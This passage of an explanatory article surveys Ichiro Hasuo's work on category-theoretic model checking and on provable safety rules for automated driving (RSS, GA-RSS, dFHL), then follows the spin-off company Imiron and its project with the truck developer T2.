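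Its speed varied from problem to problem. On one with 1,000 states, the program took about two minutes, while none of the four variants of PrIC3, an earlier probabilistic version of PDR, finished within ten. On another, with 10,000 states, it failed, while two variants of PrIC3 finished in about half a second. For systems without probabilities, it was much slower than a specialised program, taking 1.5 seconds on a problem that the specialised program solved in 4 milliseconds.

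The follow-up makes more direct use of category theory. Kori, Ascari and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis*, start from a relation between forward and backward search. Let F(X) be the set of states that the system can reach in one step from X, and let G(Y) be the set of states from which every step leads into Y. Then F(X) lies inside Y exactly when X lies inside G(Y). Category theorists call such a pair an adjunction, and the new algorithm uses it to let the backward search guide the forward one. With probabilities there is usually no suitable G, so the backward search runs on sets of probability tables, where a suitable G always exists.

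This is probably the algorithm that JST's panel had in mind. It is written in Haskell, with about 100 lines for the core and 240 for a few search strategies, and the dates fit. But the panel named neither the paper nor the method it used for comparison. The paper compares the program with PrIC3, the researchers' own 2022 algorithm and Storm, an established model checker, so the baseline could be any of the three. A 6,000-fold speedup would be a breakthrough if it were over Storm across many problems, but much less impressive if it were over a research prototype on one favourable problem. The saving in code is easier to understand, because the abstract algorithm can be written almost literally in Haskell.

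Another paper from the same year gives a clearer picture of what category theory can contribute. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, split a large Markov decision process into parts, solve each part once and combine the solutions. The question is what one has to know about each part. Suppose the system passes through the first part with probability 1/2, collecting a reward of 10, and then through the second with probability 1/2, collecting 4. Weighted by probability, the rewards are 5 and 2. The system gets through both parts with probability 1/4 and a reward of 14, so the right answer for the whole is 3.5. One cannot work this out from 5 and 2 alone, but it is easy with the probabilities:

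(1/2 × 2) + (5 × 1/2) = 3.5

The authors worked out what to record by asking what extra information would make the solutions combine in the same way as the systems. Category theory makes this requirement precise.

On models with 250,000 states, their program took 1 to 3 seconds, compared with about a minute for the standard tool PRISM. On one with 100 million states, it took 22 seconds, while PRISM had not finished after 20 minutes. But the researchers designed these models themselves, with many repeated parts, which suits the method. When they disguised some of the repetition, the time for one model rose from 21 to 83 seconds. On the smaller models, the program ran out of time when it split them all the way down to single states.

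Hasuo has continued in this direction since 2023. The 2024 papers with researchers from Nijmegen are also about checking large models piece by piece. His keynote at CONFEST 2026 was on category theory for fast model checking. His profile there lists two contributions on the subject at ATVA 2025, one with the same title as the 2023 paper on splitting and one on games that involve chance. It also lists a paper for FM 2026 on model checking for automotive applications, with a logic that covers space and time.

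## Safety rules for automated driving and the company Imiron

GA-RSS, the result that JST's panel praised most, builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, then owned by Intel, proposed in 2017. They wanted to prove that automated cars are safe without needing a complete model of any car, so they ignored the cars' internal workings. They wrote driving rules as formulas and proved that no collisions happen if everyone follows them.

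### A rule and its proof

An RSS rule has two parts, as Hasuo explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), his introduction to the method. The first is a condition on the present situation, such as the current positions and speeds, so a car can check it at any moment. The second is a proper response, a way of driving that the car switches to when the condition is about to fail. Each rule has a theorem stating that the car will not collide during the proper response if the condition holds when the response begins. A car that always responds in time is therefore safe in the scenario the rule covers.

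The simplest scenario is one car following another in a single lane. The condition is that the gap between them is larger than

v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or larger than zero, if this number is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the longest time the rear car may take to start braking
- a, the rear car's maximum acceleration
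- b_min, the rate at which the rear car then brakes, which is the hardest braking that is still comfortable
- b_max, the hardest braking the front car is capable of

The proper response is to brake at b_min after at most ρ seconds.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car makes an emergency stop while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car covers 21 m and reaches 22 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. Much of this distance is due to the slow reaction. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, which Hasuo quotes from a study of real driving, about 34 m would be enough.

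The proof must also rule out a collision before the cars have stopped. Because the front car brakes harder, the rear car can only be faster throughout, slower throughout, or slower at first and faster later. In each case the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so checking these two moments is enough.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) independently confirmed this rule at Carnegie Mellon University. They proved it in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof about a physical system.

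No rule can protect a car from everything. For example, a car cannot escape if others close in on it from all sides. The Mobileye researchers therefore assumed that all drivers follow five common-sense principles, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. The automated car has to follow them too. If there is a crash anyway, someone must have broken a principle, and that person or company is responsible. Hasuo also excludes freak events, such as a comet hitting the car in front and stopping it instantly.

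### Pulling over

The original RSS rules only cover avoiding collisions, which is not always enough. Suppose an automated car has to make an emergency stop at a particular place on the shoulder, two lanes away, and another car is driving alongside in the lane between. The automated car could keep its distance and drive past the stopping place because it has no room to change lanes, all without breaking a rule. To reach the stopping place, it has to plan ahead. It can brake and merge behind the other car, or accelerate and merge in front, though then it may be going too fast to stop in time. Cars that let their drivers look away from the road need to be able to plan such stops, because they must have somewhere safe to stop when they can no longer drive themselves.

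*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extended RSS to such cases. Its method, GA-RSS, proves that the car avoids collisions and also reaches its goal. It uses a program logic based on the work of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. A statement in Floyd–Hoare logic has the form {A} α {B}, which means that if A is true before the program α runs, B is true afterwards. For example, if x is at least 0 and the program adds 1 to it, x is then at least 1. Such statements can be chained. If {A} α {B} and {B} β {C} both hold, and A is true at the start, then C is true after running α and then β.

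The team's version, differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL), allows programs to contain differential equations, which describe continuous motion. It also gives each statement a fourth part, S, which must be true the whole time the program is running. In the statement {A} α {B} : S, α can be the proper response, A its condition, B the goal of standing still at the right place on the shoulder, and S the requirement that the car keep a safe distance from all other cars.

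The right A for the whole manoeuvre would be hard to guess, so the team splits the manoeuvre into parts: adjusting the speed, moving to the middle lane, moving to the shoulder and stopping. They choose a response for each part, then work backwards. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a car going at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop, so it must reach the shoulder at least 12.5 m before the stopping place. If a lane change takes three seconds, the car covers 30 m during each one. It must therefore start the second change at least 42.5 m before the stopping place, and the first at least 72.5 m before it. The real conditions also include the gaps to the other cars, and the team does separate calculations for merging in front and merging behind. The final rule combines them. Its condition is that at least one plan will work, and its response is to carry out a plan that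 does.

Software helps derive the rules and checks the logical steps. According to NII's announcement of the result, *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), a rule for a complex scenario takes only a few weeks to develop.

In his 2023 workshop slides, *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, Hasuo describes dFHL as theoretically not very different from the logic that André Platzer had already developed for physical systems, which KeYmaera X uses. Hasuo's team simplified that logic for the people who have to write the proofs. The research on driving does not use category theory directly, according to an interview with Hasuo in the May 2024 issue of JST News, although many of the people involved specialise in it. The main advance was a practical way of deriving rules for manoeuvres that had been too complicated for RSS.

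### Supervising a controller that nobody can verify

A proved rule is of little use if the car's software doesn't follow it, and that software is usually too complicated to verify. Engineers can address this with a simplex architecture, an older design with two controllers and a switch. The complicated controller drives most of the time. The switch is a simple module that checks the rule's condition and, when the condition is about to fail, hands control to the second controller, which carries out the proper response. The proof then only has to cover the switch and the second controller.

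Hasuo's slides include two simulated examples of pulling over. In the first, the complicated controller on its own cut in dangerously. Under the original RSS rule it drove safely but never reached the shoulder, while under the GA-RSS rule it braked, merged behind the other car and stopped on the shoulder. In the second, all three versions arrived safely, but the GA-RSS version was quicker because it could accelerate and merge in front. Hasuo asks on the slide who says that safe automated cars are "conservative and boring". The examples show that a safety rule doesn't always slow a car down, but two are too few to show how safe automated cars drive in general.

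The 2022 proof has a large gap, because it only applies if the other cars keep a constant speed. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut, Haydon, Hasuo and colleagues (2023) added a second layer. If another car speeds up or slows down, the automated car falls back on the original RSS rule and temporarily stops trying to reach the shoulder. They proved that the car reaches its goal if the others keep their speed, and that it still avoids collisions if they do not, provided nobody runs into it from behind.

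They tested this in simulation with a research planner from Mazda. In one run, the car ahead in the middle lane braked just as the automated car was accelerating to merge. The automated car braked in its own lane, resumed its plan once the other car stopped braking, and reached the stopping place. When the other car braked for longer, the automated car switched to merging behind it and also reached the stopping place. There were no collisions in any run.

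Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, studied a car in Japan turning right across the path of an oncoming car. The two cars can enter the crossing area in different orders and react to each other, which creates many cases. The researchers, again including Eberhart, Dubut and Hasuo, described each car separately and used a program to combine the descriptions. Given a few hints, the program worked out in a couple of minutes when the turning car can safely respond by braking as hard as possible.

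They then simulated 2,916 starting situations, each with eight versions of how the oncoming car might behave.

| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in at least one version | 0 | 558 |
| No collision in any version | 2,296 | 62 |

The zero is unsurprising, as Haydon and colleagues say, because the simulated cars obeyed the assumptions of the proof. The 62 are more informative, because they suggest that the condition rarely gives a false warning, and some of them might have led to a collision in a ninth version. In some of the dangerous situations, only a few of the eight versions ended in a crash. A tester could easily miss those crashes, whereas the proof covers every behaviour that the model allows.

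### Hasuo's case for proofs

Hasuo argues for proofs rather than relying on crash statistics and simulation alone. In the JST News interview, he said that testing real cars in every conceivable situation would cost too much, and that nobody can say in advance how many simulated scenarios are enough. Society has not yet agreed on how safe an automated car has to be, so manufacturers cannot tell where their liability ends. Hasuo regards this as an enormous business risk.

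His other argument is that a proof can explain why a car should be safe. A crash rate, such as the 9.1 crashes per million miles on his slides, measures how often cars crash but gives people no reason to expect that the next mile will be safe. A proof consists of steps and stated assumptions that other people can examine, object to individually and improve. Hasuo calls this "accountable safety" and contrasts it with "blackbox safety", where outsiders have to accept or reject a single claim as a whole. He sees a proof more as a way to communicate who has assumed what and who is responsible for what than as a way to establish absolute truth.

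This is a good argument, but few people can read a proof in dFHL. Hasuo proposes what he calls the lawyer model, in which specialists would check the mathematics for everyone else, much as lawyers handle the law for people without legal training. Manufacturers, regulators and standards bodies would accept the proof, and users would trust the product on that basis. Most people would still be trusting experts, but those experts would have something precise to disagree about.

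### What the theorem leaves open

These proofs guarantee safety only while their assumptions hold, so some claims for them go too far, such as the statement by Eberhart and colleagues that controllers backed by logical proofs "never go wrong". In the example with two cars at 20 m/s, suppose the road is slippery and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4. If the front car still brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance rises from 56.5 m to about 77 m. A rear car that keeps the old distance can then crash even though it follows the rule exactly.

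Perception is a harder problem, because the car calculates the condition from sensor data. If it overestimates the gap by 10 m, it starts braking 10 m too late, and if it fails to detect the car in front, it doesn't brake for it at all. In his 2022 introduction, Hasuo names machine learning as a big source of such errors and points to early work, some of it his own, on rules that tolerate measurement errors. Crash statistics have an advantage here because they include every kind of failure, even those nobody thought to model.

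Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to end traffic accidents, because other drivers will go on breaking the rules. Strauss and Mitsch partly address this with monitors that compare a running car with the model and detect when the proof no longer applies, although by then it may be too late to do much about it.

The introduction also lists remaining work on the rules. A proper response can be harsh, because it is designed to put safety ahead of comfort and fuel efficiency. The biggest task is covering every scenario, since each needs its own rule. In a scenario without one, the car relies on the complicated controller alone. Haydon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simulated car drove dangerously at an intersection even though an existing library of RSS rules was supervising it. The library was essentially applying the rule for following another car.

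Hasuo estimated in 2023 that each scenario takes one person about a month, and countries with different traffic laws need different rules. He considers the work worthwhile because a proved rule stays proved, and he calls the rules common assets of humankind. The theorems may stop describing real traffic, however, and Hasuo told JST News that safety assurance never ends because technology, society and people keep changing.

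### Statements beyond driving

Hasuo's broadest public statement on AI safety, also on the 2023 slides, is that many emerging technologies are statistical black boxes, that "we shouldn't let them operate in safety-critical domains", and that safety-critical systems should never be black boxes. He presumably means black boxes without a verified safeguard around them, since the simplex architecture on the same slides leaves a black box in control most of the time.

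In the 2024 interview, Hasuo mentioned drones, household robots and care robots as possible subjects for future safety proofs. *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems* (Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker, 2023) reports on a four-day meeting the three organised in October 2023. His own safety work still focuses mainly on driving, as did his keynote at FM 2026.

### From the laboratory to the motorway

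Industry had already begun to adopt the original RSS when Hasuo's team extended it. JST's *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology* mentions several companies that apply it to their products, as well as discussions about the standard IEEE 2846. In 2022, NII hoped that GA-RSS would also contribute to such standards.

Hasuo's team meanwhile prepared to start a company. Both 2023 papers acknowledge a grant from START, a JST programme that helps researchers start companies based on their results. The ERATO project set up an industrialisation team, which showed the work that year at car industry exhibitions near Tokyo and in Munich. The team also had a game, not open to the public, in which the player uses other cars to stop an automated car from pulling over. By May 2024, the plan was for the company to mainly maintain and improve the software so that car makers could rely on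 it for many years.

Imiron was founded on 20 August 2024, with Masakazu Adachi as its chief executive. On 5 August 2025 it announced its first project with T2, a Japanese company developing automated trucks for long-distance freight. T2 wants government approval for Level 4, at which the system does all the driving under specified conditions, such as on a particular route. According to the companies' joint announcement, T2 has to turn a huge amount of driving data into a clear safety argument in a limited number of pages. T2 supplies the routes and scenarios, including merging and splitting lanes around toll gates. Imiron turns them into rules, proves that the rules are safe and organises the argument so that others can follow it.

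The companies call this the first use of such proofs in actual operations in Japan. They also say they had already confirmed that Imiron's method works, but do not say how. In June 2026 Imiron raised 140 million yen, a small sum for the car industry.

None of this amounts to deployment yet. The 2025 announcement is about the start of a project to support T2's application, and it does not mention an approval or a truck driving under Imiron's rules. The published tests of GA-RSS are simulations, and the Mazda planner used in them is a research prototype unrelated to any car Mazda sells.
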